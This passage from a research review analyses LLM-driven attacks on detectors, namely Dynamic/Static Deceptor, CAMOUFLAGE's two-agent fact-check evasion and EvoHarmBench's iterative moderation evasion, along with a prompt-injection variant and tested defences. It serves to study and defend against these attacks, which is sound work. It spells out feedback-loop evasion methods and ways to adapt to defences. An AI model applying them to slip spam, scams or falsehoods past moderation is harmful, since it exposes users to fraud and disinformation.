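On GPT-4o, Dynamic Deceptor cost an average of $0.070 per text, compared with $0.015 for Static Deceptor. On Llama, Dynamic Deceptor used 0.117 GPU-hours and Static Deceptor used 0.025. The Reasoning and Red models thus raise both the dollar cost and the GPU time of the attack nearly fivefold.

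Even on GPT-4o's SMS spam, where they helped most, each success costs about 14 cents with Dynamic Deceptor and 6 cents with Static Deceptor. Dynamic Deceptor would produce usable texts more cheaply only if its successes kept their meaning more than twice as often as Static Deceptor's. An attacker with one message to send to a million people would hardly notice the difference in cost and might prefer the method more likely to work on that message.

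The money for one run of Dynamic Deceptor would also pay for four runs of Static Deceptor. If each run succeeded 25% of the time independently of the others, at least one of the four would succeed 68% of the time, compared with 52% for Dynamic Deceptor. The real figure would probably be lower, since some texts are easier to disguise than others. Sultana and colleagues found that the different attacks succeeded on many of the same texts. They did not compare the attacks at equal cost, so it is unclear whether adding roles works better than making more attempts.

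It is also hard to separate the value of feedback from that of a good first attempt, because Dynamic Deceptor achieved a notable share of its successes before any feedback. Singh and colleagues found that single rewrites by GPT-3.5 also reduced detectors' accuracy. Averaged over four sets of rewrites, accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original level, depending on the model and dataset. Those detectors were much smaller than GPT-4o, and some of their errors were on real news, so the numbers are not directly comparable with those from an attack on GPT-4o.

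### An unknown target

An attacker often doesn't know which LLM a platform uses. Sultana and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o for all the attacking roles, including the Similarity Checker, and Llama-3-70B as the target. The attacker could still submit every version and see its label.

| Texts | Llama attacks Llama | GPT-4o attacks Llama | GPT-4o attacks GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 64% | 53% | 52% |
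| Second spam dataset | 61% | 48% | 47% |
| Hateful tweets | 99% | 93% | 97% |
| Toxic comments | 86% | 53% | 75% |
| False statements (LIAR) | 100% | 61% | 65% |

Except on toxic comments, GPT-4o did about as well against Llama as against itself. Sultana and colleagues conclude that success depends heavily on how well the attacking model writes. But Llama writing against itself did better on every dataset, and Llama is not obviously the better writer.

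The checker is a more likely explanation for some of the gap. GPT-4o rejects drastic rewrites more often than Llama does, so replacing Llama with GPT-4o on the attacking side changes both the writer and the strictness of the check. Llama may also be better at predicting what will fool Llama. To separate these effects, researchers could have kept GPT-4o as the checker and used Llama as the writer.

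Sultana and colleagues also tested whether Dynamic Deceptor's successful rewrites would evade detectors that had played no part in the attack. These were smaller classifiers rather than other large chatbots, and they included a BERT model for toxic comments and a 2017 detector for hateful tweets. They misclassified 68% to 100% of GPT-4o's rewrites and 82% to 100% of Llama's, and they missed all the rewritten hateful tweets.

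These rates exclude texts on which the original attack failed. For example, 86% of GPT-4o's successful SMS spam rewrites also fooled the smaller classifier, but those make up about 44% of the messages the attack started with. That classifier also missed roughly 10% of spam before any rewriting. The perfect transfer rate for hateful tweets would be expected if the rewrites were no longer hateful.

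### Did the harmful content survive?

Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that many rewritten tweets and comments had become less aggressive. One tweet insulted a person and rated them on a scale from 1 to 10. The Red model, instructed to remove hateful or offensive language and make the tweet respectful, kept the rating but replaced the insult with "this person". In another example, an abusive comment to a Wikipedia editor lost its swearing and became an ordinary, if irritated, complaint, so a detector that passes it is probably right.

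Moderators might even want such a rewrite. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) describes a system in which an LLM rephrases hate speech, checks that the content is the same and evaluates the toxicity of the result. Static Deceptor uses much the same three steps. *LLM in the Loop* aims to produce harmless counterparts to hateful posts, so a rewrite that no longer counts as hateful is a success for that system too. A changed label and a high similarity score are therefore not enough to tell whether a rewrite Evaded the detector or actually improved the text.

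A counterargument is that detectors that depend heavily on vocabulary may well miss hateful posts in polite language. Sultana and colleagues found that detectors react strongly to slang. Detoxify, a small classifier from 2020, gave a toxicity score of 0.966 to a sentence that advised against using a certain insult. But showing that detectors miss polite hate requires rewrites that people still recognise as hateful, and Sultana and colleagues report no systematic human ratings.

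Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected such ratings for a simpler attack in *HateBench*. They used 120 hateful texts written by LLMs to attack three detectors: Google's Perspective, OpenAI's Moderation service and the open classifier TweetHate. In one attack, BLOOMZ-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, paraphrased the whole text. Others, such as TextFooler, changed words or characters. Three of the researchers then judged samples of the results. They counted a text as equally hateful only if it remained hateful and targeted the same group.

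| Detector | Paraphrase: success rate | Equally hateful | Product | TextFooler: success rate | Equally hateful | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 82% | 35% | 29% | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| Moderation | 94% | 44% | 42% | 97% | 93% | 90% |
| TweetHate | 83% | 39% | 33% | 98% | 86% | 84% |

More than half of the paraphrases that fooled a detector had lost the hateful content or changed its target. TextFooler, which substitutes individual words, preserved both much more often, especially when the researchers barred it from changing words that refer to identity groups. With that restriction, it succeeded 85% to 96% of the time, and at least 95% of the sampled results were as hateful as the originals. Word substitution worked poorly on factual claims, where one new word can change a date, but it seems to suit hate speech. It also needed far more queries than paraphrasing, 207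 to 329 per text compared with 11 to 19.

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated these attacks in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* and found the same weakness in paraphrasing. Of ten paraphrases that passed Perspective, four were no longer hateful and five no longer targeted the same group. The researchers suspect that BLOOMZ-3B's safety training is partly responsible. If so, GPT-4o may soften hateful text even more.

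Their test of OpenAI's newer Moderation model shows how much this can distort a comparison. Ordinary TextFooler, which can remove the target of the hatred, had a success rate 1.7 percentage points higher against the new model than against the old one. When TextFooler had to leave identity words alone, its success rate was 13 points lower against the new model, so the new model looked clearly better only under the restricted attack. Becker and colleagues consider the new model "plausibly correct" in not flagging some of the ordinary TextFooler examples.

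The similarity figures for Dynamic Deceptor give more reason for doubt. On hateful tweets, Llama's checker gave the rewrites an average of 7.7 out of 10, but their embedding similarity, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, averaged only 0.10. GPT-4o's rewrites scored 8.6 with the checker and 0.52 with the encoder. For comparison, the paraphrases from Shen and colleagues averaged 0.54 to 0.59 with the same kind of encoder, and most of those that people judged were not equally hateful.

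Sultana and colleagues reject embedding similarity as a measure. In their example, one sentence calls a project a complete success and another calls it a complete failure. The encoder scored the pair at 0.82, while GPT-4o's checker scored it 1 out of 10. This is a good reason to distrust high embedding scores, but it does much less to explain an average as low as 0.10. Llama often added extra text, which probably contributed to the low average.

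A spammer may not care about preserving a message's exact meaning. In one SMS example, a vague customer-service announcement became a notice about subscription changes, with the same telephone number. The pretext changed, but the message is still meant to make the recipient call. Sultana and colleagues reasonably argue that this serves the spammer's purpose, though it stretches the definition of an adversarial example.

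However, many of the spam rewrites had placeholders in place of links, telephone numbers or email addresses. An attacker could put these details back by hand, but Sultana and colleagues did not test whether the completed messages would still get past the detector. The detector may have flagged the original messages because of their links.

A message without a link can still be a scam. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), an analysis of mobile messaging scams, distinguishes scams that ask for a click from those that need only a reply, such as messages supposedly sent to a wrong number. Of the models it tested, a Mistral model fine-tuned to detect fraud missed the most reply-based scams and the fewest click-based ones. Removing a link can therefore help a scam that works through conversation, but it ruins one that depends on the victim visiting a page.

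Sultana and colleagues found that the Attacking model sometimes inserted fictional scenarios when it rewrote falsehoods, and that the checker still gave these versions high scores. Presenting a claim as part of a story can change what it asserts. Such changes might account for some of the 100% success against Llama on LIAR, but Sultana and colleagues do not report how often the model inserted these scenarios.

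GPT-4o's results on SMS spam are probably the most informative, because the stricter checker accepted those rewrites and softening the language does not make spam harmless. The near-total success on hateful tweets is the weakest evidence of a flaw in the detector.

### Three defences

Sultana and colleagues tested three defences against rewrites that had already fooled the target and against CombinedAttack, a prompt-injection attack. CombinedAttack inserts a fake answer and an instruction to ignore the task, without rewording the text. Its success rate was at most 6% on GPT-4o but 38% to 100% on Llama.

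The first defence measures perplexity, which is how surprising a language model finds a text. For a text of $T$ tokens $w_1,\ldots,w_T$,

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1})\right).$$

Sultana and colleagues used Llama-2-13B-chat to calculate perplexity, which is high for garbled text, and set the threshold so that the filter flagged at most 1% of unaltered texts. They tested the filter on whole texts and on short windows, which should reveal a single strange passage in an otherwise normal message.

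The second defence asks an LLM whether someone has subtly altered the text to manipulate a model. The third has GPT-4o paraphrase each text before the target classifies it, to try to undo the disguise. The table shows how often each defence failed across the five datasets and both target models.

| Defence | What counts as failure | Dynamic Deceptor | Static Deceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, whole text | Rewrite not flagged | 91–100% | 77–100% |
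| Perplexity, short windows | Rewrite not flagged | 98–100% | 98–100% |
| LLM check | Rewrite not flagged | 95–100% | 92–100% |
| Paraphrasing | Target still wrong | 75–99% | 60–100% |

Perplexity filtering fails because LLMs write fluent prose, which the filter treats as normal. It did best against the spam that Static Deceptor rewrote for Llama, catching 23% of rewrites in the larger dataset and 15% of the SMS messages. The attack often left only fragments in those sets, so the filter may have been catching the bad rewrites. Checking perplexity in short windows worked against some prompt injections, including 93% of CombinedAttack's examples on the larger spam dataset, but caught almost none of the rewordings.

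The LLM check flagged a larger share of unaltered texts than of altered ones in 19 of the 20 combinations of attack, target and dataset, and it flagged up to 32% of unaltered texts. On toxic comments with Llama as the target, for instance, it flagged 31% of the unaltered comments and none of Dynamic Deceptor's rewrites.

The check seems to have reacted to offensive or suspicious content, which the attack had removed. Another of Sultana and colleagues' results supports this. An existing prompt for detecting injections flagged 35% to 92% of unaltered spam messages, hateful tweets, toxic comments and false statements, but no film reviews. With a simpler prompt, the LLM found every injection by CombinedAttack with no false alarms, because an order to ignore the task is easy to recognise. A well-written rephrasing contains no comparable sign of manipulation, so the detector would need the original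 text to identify what had changed.

Paraphrasing helped somewhat with spam, restoring the correct label for 16% to 25% of Dynamic Deceptor's messages and 14% to 40% of Static Deceptor's, although the 40% is only ten of 25 messages. Spam still has to sell something or get the recipient to respond, so paraphrasing may make that purpose visible again.

On hateful tweets and toxic comments, paraphrasing restored the correct label in fewer than 8% of cases. Sultana and colleagues point out that LLMs tend to remove hatred when they paraphrase, which works against the defence. A paraphrase also cannot restore an insult that the attack deleted. Paraphrasing every post on a platform before checking it might even hide ordinary hate speech from the detector. The experiment included only successful attacks, so it did not measure this risk.

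As a fourth measure, Sultana and colleagues suggest training LLMs to refuse to write messages that resemble spam, as they refuse other harmful requests, but they did not test this. Such training would make the attacking model more likely to refuse but would not improve the detector. An attacker could still use an open-weight model such as Llama-3-70B and try to undo its safety training.

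## Two agents against fact-checking systems

Fact-checking systems look up evidence about a statement, which Dynamic Deceptor's targets did not do, so an attacker must also get past that evidence. Bethany and Chiang (2025), in *CAMOUFLAGE*, attacked four such systems with two LLM agents, which saw only the verdict ("true" or "false") and could submit at most ten versions of each claim. The April 2026 paper by Bethany and colleagues revises this work, giving the same success rates with more cautious explanations. The two papers describe the same experiment, so the second doesn't replicate the first.

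### Retrieving evidence and comparing it

If $R(x)$ is the evidence that the system retrieves for a claim $x$, such as web pages or encyclopedia articles, and $V$ is the language model's comparison of the two, the verdict is

$$f(x)=V\bigl(x,R(x)\bigr).$$

The claim enters the formula twice, so a new wording can spoil the search, the comparison or both.

Replacing one word in a claim usually doesn't stop a fact-checking system from finding the right evidence or checking the claim against it. For example, a false claim might say that a bridge opened in 1932, when it opened in 1937. If an attacker changes "opened" to "debuted", a search for the bridge's name still finds the right page, and the year on that page still contradicts the claim. The name and the year matter most, and the attacker can't change those without making a different claim.

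In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) tested the two steps separately. They fine-tuned three models released between 2019 and 2024 (RoBERTa, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B) to compare claims with evidence, and supplied the correct evidence. On FEVER, a benchmark of short claims about Wikipedia facts, replacing about a tenth of the words with WordNet synonyms lowered accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points, while a neutral paraphrase lowered it by 3 to 4. A FEVER claim has only about eight words, so one badly chosen synonym can change what it asserts. On a benchmark with longer claims, synonyms lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points.

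Vague wording did much more damage. In one of their tests, an LLM replaced specific details with vaguer ones, such as "50 days" with "approximately one and a half months". RoBERTa then classified as true 38% of the FEVER claims it had correctly recognised as false, even with the correct evidence. The vague wording also made that evidence harder to find. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the share of correct pages in the top five results fell by 54 percentage points for keyword search and 44 for embedding search. Repeating part of the claim, by contrast, fooled RoBERTa fairly often (25% on FEVER) but hardly affected the search, because all the original words were still there.

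Bethany and Chiang's attacker controls only the claim. An attacker could also tamper with the evidence, for instance by planting fabricated pages. The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) treats this as a separate kind of attack.

### Ten rounds of rewriting

The two agents are both GPT-4o. The Attacker Agent receives the claim with a set of instructions and writes one new version. Four automatic checks follow. Two of them measure similarity to the original, one with sentence embeddings from a model called MPNet and one with BERTScore. GPT-4o then judges whether the core assertion is the same, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini judges whether the text is coherent. The target also labels the new version. For an original claim $x$ with true label $y^*$, a rewrite $\tilde{x}$ succeeds only if

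$$\begin{aligned}
&S_{\text{MPNet}}(\tilde{x},x)\geq 0.61, && S_{\text{BERT}}(\tilde{x},x)\geq 0.77,\\
&\mathrm{Same}(\tilde{x},x)=1, && \mathrm{Coh}(\tilde{x})=1, \qquad f(\tilde{x})\neq y^{*}.
\end{aligned}$$

The attacker is assumed to know $y^*$, which is reasonable, since someone spreading a falsehood on purpose knows that it is false.

If any condition fails, the Prompt Optimization Agent receives the claim, the current instructions, the rewrite, the results of the checks and the target's label. It writes new instructions for the Attacker Agent but doesn't edit the claim itself. The Attacker Agent then tries again, and the loop ends after a success or ten rounds.

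In the published algorithm, the target labels every rewrite, including those that have failed a check on meaning. This uses up queries, but the agents learn which wordings change the verdict and can bring such a wording closer to the original in a later round. This happened in one of Bethany and Chiang's examples, where the claim, which the dataset labels false, was that Senator Raphael Warnock "voted with Biden to slash Medicare spending". The first rewrites were similar enough to the original but did not change the verdict. The fourth changed the verdict but had drifted too far from the original wording. The agents then restored some of the original terms, and the new version passed every check.

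Bethany and Chiang tested three variants of the attack. In Full History, the Prompt Optimization Agent sees all earlier attempts, and in Previous Step it sees only the latest one. Attacker Only leaves that agent out. The Attacker Agent still gets ten attempts, but its instructions stay the same, so the attempts differ only because the model's output is random. In all three variants, the attack increases the randomness of the output after the fifth round to get more varied rewrites.

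### Results on four systems

The claims came from LIAR-New, a dataset of political statements that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated. Bethany and Chiang left out statements that lacked the context needed to verify them, then drew 500 from the rest. They counted "half-true" as true and "mostly false" as false.

Three of the four targets use recent language models and search the live web. Verifact follows a design from *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection* (2024) and runs on GPT-4o-mini. ICL prompts Qwen2-VL-72B, a 2024 model, with worked examples. The third is Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity. The fourth, ClaimBuster, is a 2017 system that finds evidence by matching words.

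| Target | Accuracy before the attack | Claims first classified correctly | Attacker Only | Previous Step | Full History |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.2% | 431 | 14.55% | 18.14% | 19.95% |
| ICL | 71.2% | 356 | 20.11% | 25.00% | 30.35% |
| Verifact | 82.4% | 412 | 35.92% | 39.56% | 40.34% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.0% | 305 | 95.02% | 93.05% | 97.02% |

The 2025 paper's headline result is an average success rate of 46.92%, the unweighted mean of the last column. ClaimBuster accounts for about half of it, and the other three systems average 30%. ClaimBuster often answered that it did not have enough information about a reworded claim, and Bethany and Chiang counted this answer as an error. An attacker may be satisfied with no verdict, but giving no verdict is a different failure from rating a false claim as true. The 2026 revision treats ClaimBuster as a legacy case and gives the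 range for the other three systems, 19.95% to 40.34%.

The revision contains a small statistical mistake. Bethany and Chiang define the success rate over the claims that the target first classified correctly, and the numbers fit this definition. For example, Perplexity's rate of 19.95% matches 86 successes out of 431 claims, but no whole number of successes out of 500. Yet Bethany and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals as if every rate covered 500 claims, which makes the intervals too narrow. With the right denominators, the 95% interval for Perplexity widens from about ±3.5 to ±3.8 points, and the one for ICL from ±4.0 to ±4.8. The wider intervals don't threaten the main result, but they matter for the smaller differences between variants.

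None of the targets performed very well even before the attacks. About 85% of the statements in LIAR-New are false, so a program that always answered "false" would be about 85% accurate. Only Perplexity did slightly better. If the sample had the same proportion of false statements, Perplexity's accuracy and average recall imply that it recognised about 95% of the false statements but only 38% of the true ones.

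The experiment also counts an attack as a success whether it gets a true claim labeled false or a false claim labeled true. Neither paper reports the two separately, but the same arithmetic gives a minimum for the number of false claims labeled true. Perplexity would have classified about 403 false claims and 28 true ones correctly. Even if the attack flipped all 28 true claims, the other 58 successes were false claims that passed as true, or 14% of the 403. Most of the attack's successes against Perplexity were therefore the kind a disinformation campaign wants.

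### What the second agent adds

Repeated rewriting under fixed instructions does most of the work. Attacker Only reached 66% of Full History's success rate on ICL, 73% on Perplexity, 89% on Verifact and 98% on ClaimBuster. Adding the Prompt Optimization Agent with its full history raised the success rate by 10.2 points on ICL, 5.4 on Perplexity, 4.4 on Verifact and 2.0 on ClaimBuster. (The text of the 2026 paper puts the smallest gain on a modern system at 5.35 points, but its own table gives 4.42 for Verifact.)

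Some of these gains may be due to chance. If we treat the runs as independent samples, the gain on ICL is about three standard errors, which is hard to explain by chance. The gain on Perplexity is about two, and the gains on Verifact and ClaimBuster are about 1.3. A claim-by-claim comparison would be more sensitive, but neither paper gives one, and each variant ran only once. On ClaimBuster, Previous Step did slightly worse than having no second agent, so differences of two points probably mean little.

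Bethany and colleagues' claim that the second agent helps most against the most robust targets is only roughly true. Perplexity was the hardest target, but the second agent's gain was nearly twice as large against ICL. It still makes sense that feedback matters little against ClaimBuster, where almost any rewrite works.

In Attacker Only, the Attacker Agent never learns that an attempt failed, so it doesn't test a single LLM that reflects on its own mistakes, as they also claim. The comparison therefore measures the value of feedback, not whether a second agent is needed to use it. One GPT-4o conversation containing the failed attempts and their scores might do just as well, as Xu and colleagues found when they compared single conversations with multi-agent systems on other tasks.

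A comparison with ten different fixed instructions is also missing. Attacker Only uses the same instruction ten times, so its attempts may resemble one another. Leite and colleagues tested variety without feedback by rewriting each FEVER claim with 15 persuasion techniques, such as slogans or appeals to popularity. When RoBERTa had the correct evidence, a randomly chosen technique got 7% of the recognised false claims past it, but for 76% of the claims at least one of the 15 versions passed. An attacker who saw only labels could find that version within 15 submissions. The rewrites had to preserve the truth value but not the exact meaning, which makes the task easier than Bethany and Chiang's.

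The full attack costs $0.30 to $0.50 per claim at GPT-4o's prices, several times as much as Dynamic Deceptor. Against Perplexity, it costs $1.50 to $2.50 per success, counting any successes that changed the claim's meaning. An attacker could save money by stopping early, since Full History had 60% to 75% of its successes within four rounds. Bethany and Chiang thought that more than ten queries might raise the success rate, but the expected gain in the revision is less than two percentage points.

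### The unequal comparison with word-level attacks

Both papers compare the two agents with four older attacks that change words or characters: TextFooler, CLARE, TextBugger and DeepWordBug. The best of these reached 3.9% on ICL, 2.2% on Verifact, 1.2% on Perplexity and 26.6% on ClaimBuster, but the older attacks had a serious handicap in this comparison.

All four need the target's confidence scores, which fact-checking systems don't provide. Bethany and Chiang therefore ran them against a surrogate that does provide scores, a RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned on the older LIAR dataset. It classifies claims without looking up evidence, so there is no particular reason to expect a word swap that fools it to also fool a system that searches the web. The two agents, by contrast, could test each rewrite on the real target and stop at the first success. Bethany and Chiang call this "not an entirely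 fair comparison".

In the 2026 revision, Bethany and colleagues try to fix this with the Attacker Only results. That variant succeeds 15% to 36% of the time on the modern systems without any prompt optimisation, so they conclude that most of the advantage comes from rewriting whole sentences. But Attacker Only also gets ten tries at the real target, so its results don't separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of access. They could have included one of the word-level attacks they cite that need only labels, or selected the LLM's rewrites on the surrogate as well.

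*DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made a somewhat fairer comparison, because neither its agents nor the character-level attacks had access to the target systems while preparing their texts. Its GPT-4o agents rewrite a claim, evaluate the result and choose the next strategy. They practised on a search-enabled version of GPT-4o, then submitted the finished claims to three other fact-checking systems. They succeeded 19% to 31% of the time, compared with 4% to 12% for misspellings, lookalike letters and other character changes. Rewriting therefore seems to work better than character changes. It also transfers between systems, which Bethany and colleagues did not test. But Ou and colleagues did not compare their agents with word substitution or plain paraphrasing, so the results don't show how much the agents' planning contributed.

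### Whether the claim survives

Three graduate students helped Bethany and Chiang set their two similarity thresholds. For 200 pairs of original and rewritten claims from outside the main experiment, sampled to cover high and low similarity scores, the students judged whether the rewrite was coherent and whether it made the same core claim. They agreed perfectly on coherence but less on meaning, where Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two judges, was 0.610. That is a respectable level of agreement, but it still leaves plenty of disagreement.

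The researchers then chose thresholds so strict that these and the two GPT checks together rejected every rewrite the students had rejected, along with many acceptable ones. Strict thresholds were a sensible choice, but the checks accepted no bad rewrites only on the same 200 pairs used to set the thresholds, so the error rate on new claims is probably higher.

The successful rewrites are also an unrepresentative sample, because the attack keeps only those that change the verdict, and a rewrite that changes the claim's meaning is more likely to do so. Suppose that 3% of the rewrites that pass the checks have lost the original meaning and all of these change the verdict, while only 10% of the faithful rewrites do. Out of 1,000 such rewrites, 30 unfaithful and 97 faithful ones would succeed, so nearly a quarter of the successes would be invalid. To find the real share, people would have to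 judge the successful rewrites. According to the 2025 abstract, human studies had validated that the rewrites preserved meaning, but according to the revision, those studies did not cover the successful rewrites.

Bethany and Chiang's published examples give some cause for concern, because six of the nine rewrites add a hedge. One original claim was that Senator Warnock voted for deep cuts to Medicare. In the final version, he "ostensibly" backs measures that "could impact" Medicare allocations, which is hardly an accusation. Another false claim was that unnamed people had passed the flu off as COVID-19. The rewritten claim is only that a narrative to this effect exists, which is true, so a fact-checking system that accepts it is correct. A third rewrite changes a law to a proposal.

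Other examples preserve the meaning of the original claim. One rewrote, in more formal language, the true claim that the United States had ordered millions of smallpox vaccines during a monkeypox outbreak, and the target then classified it as false.

In *AtomEval*, Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how much such changes can inflate a success rate. They had GPT-4.1 (a 2025 model) and the smaller Mistral-7B each rewrite 400 false FEVER claims in five ways. The targets were a fine-tuned Gemma-7B and a fine-tuned BERT that received fixed evidence. To test whether a rewrite was valid, a program split the original claim into its subject, relation, object and any details that affect its truth, such as dates, quantities and negations. The rewrite had to imply every part. The program's verdicts matched those of two experts on 87.5% of 400 sampled pairs.

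| Writer and method | Target | Verdict changed | Verdict changed, similarity at least 0.65 | Verdict changed, false claim preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, leaving out details | Gemma-7B | 41.1% | 40.3% | 2.1% |
| Mistral-7B, leaving out details | Gemma-7B | 78.4% | 32.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1, more complex claims | BERT | 57.1% | 55.3% | 51.7% |
| Mistral-7B, more complex claims | BERT | 90.0% | 60.7% | 15.1% |

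In the first row, requiring a minimum embedding similarity removed almost none of GPT-4.1's invalid successes. Bethany and Chiang use a similar embedding threshold, 0.61, so their other checks have to catch most such cases. A capable model can also fool a verifier while keeping the false claim intact, as the third row shows. When Cen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 repair 40 invalid successes to restore the original claim, only nine still fooled the target.

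Bethany and Chiang's results probably don't shrink that much, since GPT-4o checked that each rewrite kept its core assertion, while Cen and colleagues' writers had no such check. But even with a careful method, it is hard to judge whether a hedged rewrite still makes the original claim. Cen and colleagues' program accepted a rewrite that attributed a film's false date to "insider reports", although this arguably asserts only that the reports exist.

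Checking meaning during the attack helps. Ou and colleagues ran their attack on the practice system with and without the agent that guards against changes in meaning, and applied the same validity test at the end. Without the guard, the attack changed the verdict slightly more often (43.3% against 42.1%), but its valid success rate was 23.1%, compared with 36.6% with the guard. The guard's feedback evidently helped the writer produce rewrites that remained valid. However, the final test was more lenient than the one inside the loop, and people judged the borderline cases.

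### Four patterns in the successful rewrites

Bethany and Chiang compared the original claims with the successful rewrites from Full History, and the revision groups the differences into four patterns:

- **Hedging:** words such as "might", "some", "reportedly" and "potentially" became more common.
- **Length:** the average claim grew from 103 characters to between 132 and 159, depending on the target.
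- **Complexity:** reading ease fell from 64 to between 40 and 43.
- **Structure:** the rewrites had different grammar, and turning an original into its rewrite took 70 to 86 character edits on average.

Reading ease here is the Flesch score, which is higher for easier text:

$$\mathrm{FRE}=206.835-1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}-84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}.$$

Longer sentences and longer words both lower readability. The original claims read at about an eighth-grade level and the rewrites at college level. The patterns overlap, since adding qualifications to a sentence also makes it longer and harder to read.

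The comparison can't establish that complicated wording fools fact-checking systems, because it leaves out the rewrites that failed, which may have been just as long and hedged. The first instructions to the Attacker Agent also asked for subtle complications, so the patterns may partly reflect what GPT-4o was told to write. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns are correlations and suggest testing them by restricting the writer to one pattern at a time.

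Leite and colleagues come closer to such a test, because each of their rewrites used a single named technique. Their results support the view that vagueness damages both the search and the comparison. They also found that several techniques that only distract from the claim, such as raising an unrelated topic, almost never got a false claim past a model that had the correct evidence, so adding words is not enough by itself.

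The revision's explanation of why some targets resist better is weaker still. Bethany and colleagues point to the method of search, the connection between search and comparison, and accuracy before the attack. But the four systems differ in all these respects and also run on different models, so nobody can tell which difference matters. Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, since Verifact was more accurate than ICL but easier to fool. Live web search can't fully explain Perplexity's resistance either, since ICL and Verifact used Google.

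Searching the web may have helped all three in a way that would not help with new falsehoods, which have no published fact-check to find. Ou and colleagues noticed that their practice system often found a published fact-check containing the exact claim and its verdict. LIAR-New's statements come from PolitiFact, so the same could have happened in Bethany and Chiang's experiment, and some rewrites may have worked by making the published verdict harder to find.

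### Simplifying the claim first

The drop in reading ease suggested a defence. Before the fact-checking system processes a claim, GPT-4o rewrites it in plain, direct language, removes unclear qualifiers and tries to keep the facts the same. Bethany and Chiang applied this defence to the successful Full History rewrites.

| Target | Attack success without defence | With simplification | Relative reduction |
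|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 30.35% | 10.57% | 65% |
| Verifact | 40.34% | 20.77% | 49% |
| Perplexity | 19.95% | 10.43% | 48% |
| ClaimBuster | 97.02% | 58.28% | 40% |

Simplification raised reading ease by 10 to 14 points, roughly half the drop the attack had caused. It also worked far better than the paraphrasing defence did against Dynamic Deceptor. One likely reason is that a false claim can still be checked after the padding is removed, whereas a softened insult leaves nothing to detect.

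However, the attacker could not adapt to the simplifier, because it was added after the agents had optimised their rewrites against the undefended systems. A real attacker would submit claims to the defended system and keep only those that survived simplification. If the simplifier removes "reportedly", for instance, the Prompt Optimization Agent could look for a change that the simplifier leaves alone. The success rates with simplification should therefore be read as applying only to rewrites made without knowledge of the defence. An attack designed for it would probably do better.

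Part of the reduction might also have occurred without simplification. The attack had selected rewrites that the target misclassified once, and the target would probably classify some of them correctly on a second try. The researchers could have measured this by resubmitting the same rewrites unchanged, but they report no such control, either here or for the original claims.

Simplification would be easy to add to many fact-checking systems, because some already do something similar. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) describes earlier methods that turn a messy social media post into one clear claim or split a passage into simple statements to check separately. Ou and colleagues propose two other defences but tested neither. Developers could fine-tune the comparison model on pairs of original and reworded claims, or have the system check its own search queries and the quality of its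 sources before it reaches a verdict.

Neither of Bethany's papers reports how simplification affects ordinary claims. It could distort honest ones by removing qualifiers they need to be accurate. If the simplifier turns "the drug may reduce the risk of stroke" into "the drug reduces the risk of stroke", the system will check a stronger claim than the original and may label a careful statement false.

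## EvoHarmBench and repeated rewriting against content moderation

People who want to post forbidden content often disguise it, and if a platform still blocks the post, they change it again. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) automates this cycle. The attack starts from posts that real users had already disguised. A language model then rewrites them over 12 rounds, guided by the detector's responses.

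### From users' posts to shared instructions

Jian and colleagues, a team at Alibaba, collected 5,002 Chinese posts from shopping, social media and local-service platforms. Each post had passed the platform's moderation before users reported it. The team used an LLM to keep only posts that seemed to disguise their content on purpose. The posts fall into five categories: gambling and fraud, pornography, abuse, spam, and "traffic diversion", advertising that steers users to a contact elsewhere.

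Five professional moderators labelled the posts. For each post, two moderators independently recorded the category, the plain meaning and the disguising strategy, and a third checked the result. The strategies include sound-alike characters, characters split into their parts, inserted symbols and coded expressions.

A program then grouped the posts by embedding similarity into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 posts. The attack searches for one instruction that works on a whole cluster rather than the best rewrite of each post. A spammer would likewise want one instruction that works for every message in a campaign.

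### Twelve rounds of revision

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a 2025 model, plays all the attacking roles. It first rewrites every post in the cluster according to the current instruction. The target passes or blocks each rewrite and gives a short reason. DeepSeek then compares each rewrite with the original and rates from 1 to 5 how well a person could still recognise the harmful content. Finally, it works out what went wrong and revises the instruction. The new instruction calls for heavier disguise if the target blocked the rewrites, or for keeping more of the content if they passed but lost their meaning.

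Let $b_i$ be 1 if the target passes the rewrite of post $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $c_i=(r_i-1)/4$, where $r_i$ is the rating. An instruction's score on a cluster of $n$ posts is the average product of the two:

$$\frac{b_1c_1+b_2c_2+\dots+b_nc_n}{n}.$$

A new instruction replaces the old one only if it scores higher on the same posts.

In the final results, a rewrite counts as a success if the target lets it through and $c_i\geq 0.5$, which means a rating of at least 3. For posts with contact details, a 3 means the details are mostly complete but take considerable reasoning to recover. Some rewrites may therefore count as successes even though few readers would bother to work out the contact details.

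The attacker also gets more feedback than a real user would, because the target's stated reasons can reveal which clue led it to flag a rewrite. Roblox, by contrast, just replaces a blocked chat message with hash signs, according to *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026). Jian and colleagues did not test their attack with feedback limited to the target's label.

### Results on large and small models

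The targets were LLMs whose prompts named the category of content to look for. Seven were large 2026 models accessed through commercial services. The table shows how many of the users' original posts each missed, and how many rewrites succeeded after 12 rounds.

| Target | Original posts missed | Success after 12 rounds | Success among posts first detected, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 61% |
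| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 58% |
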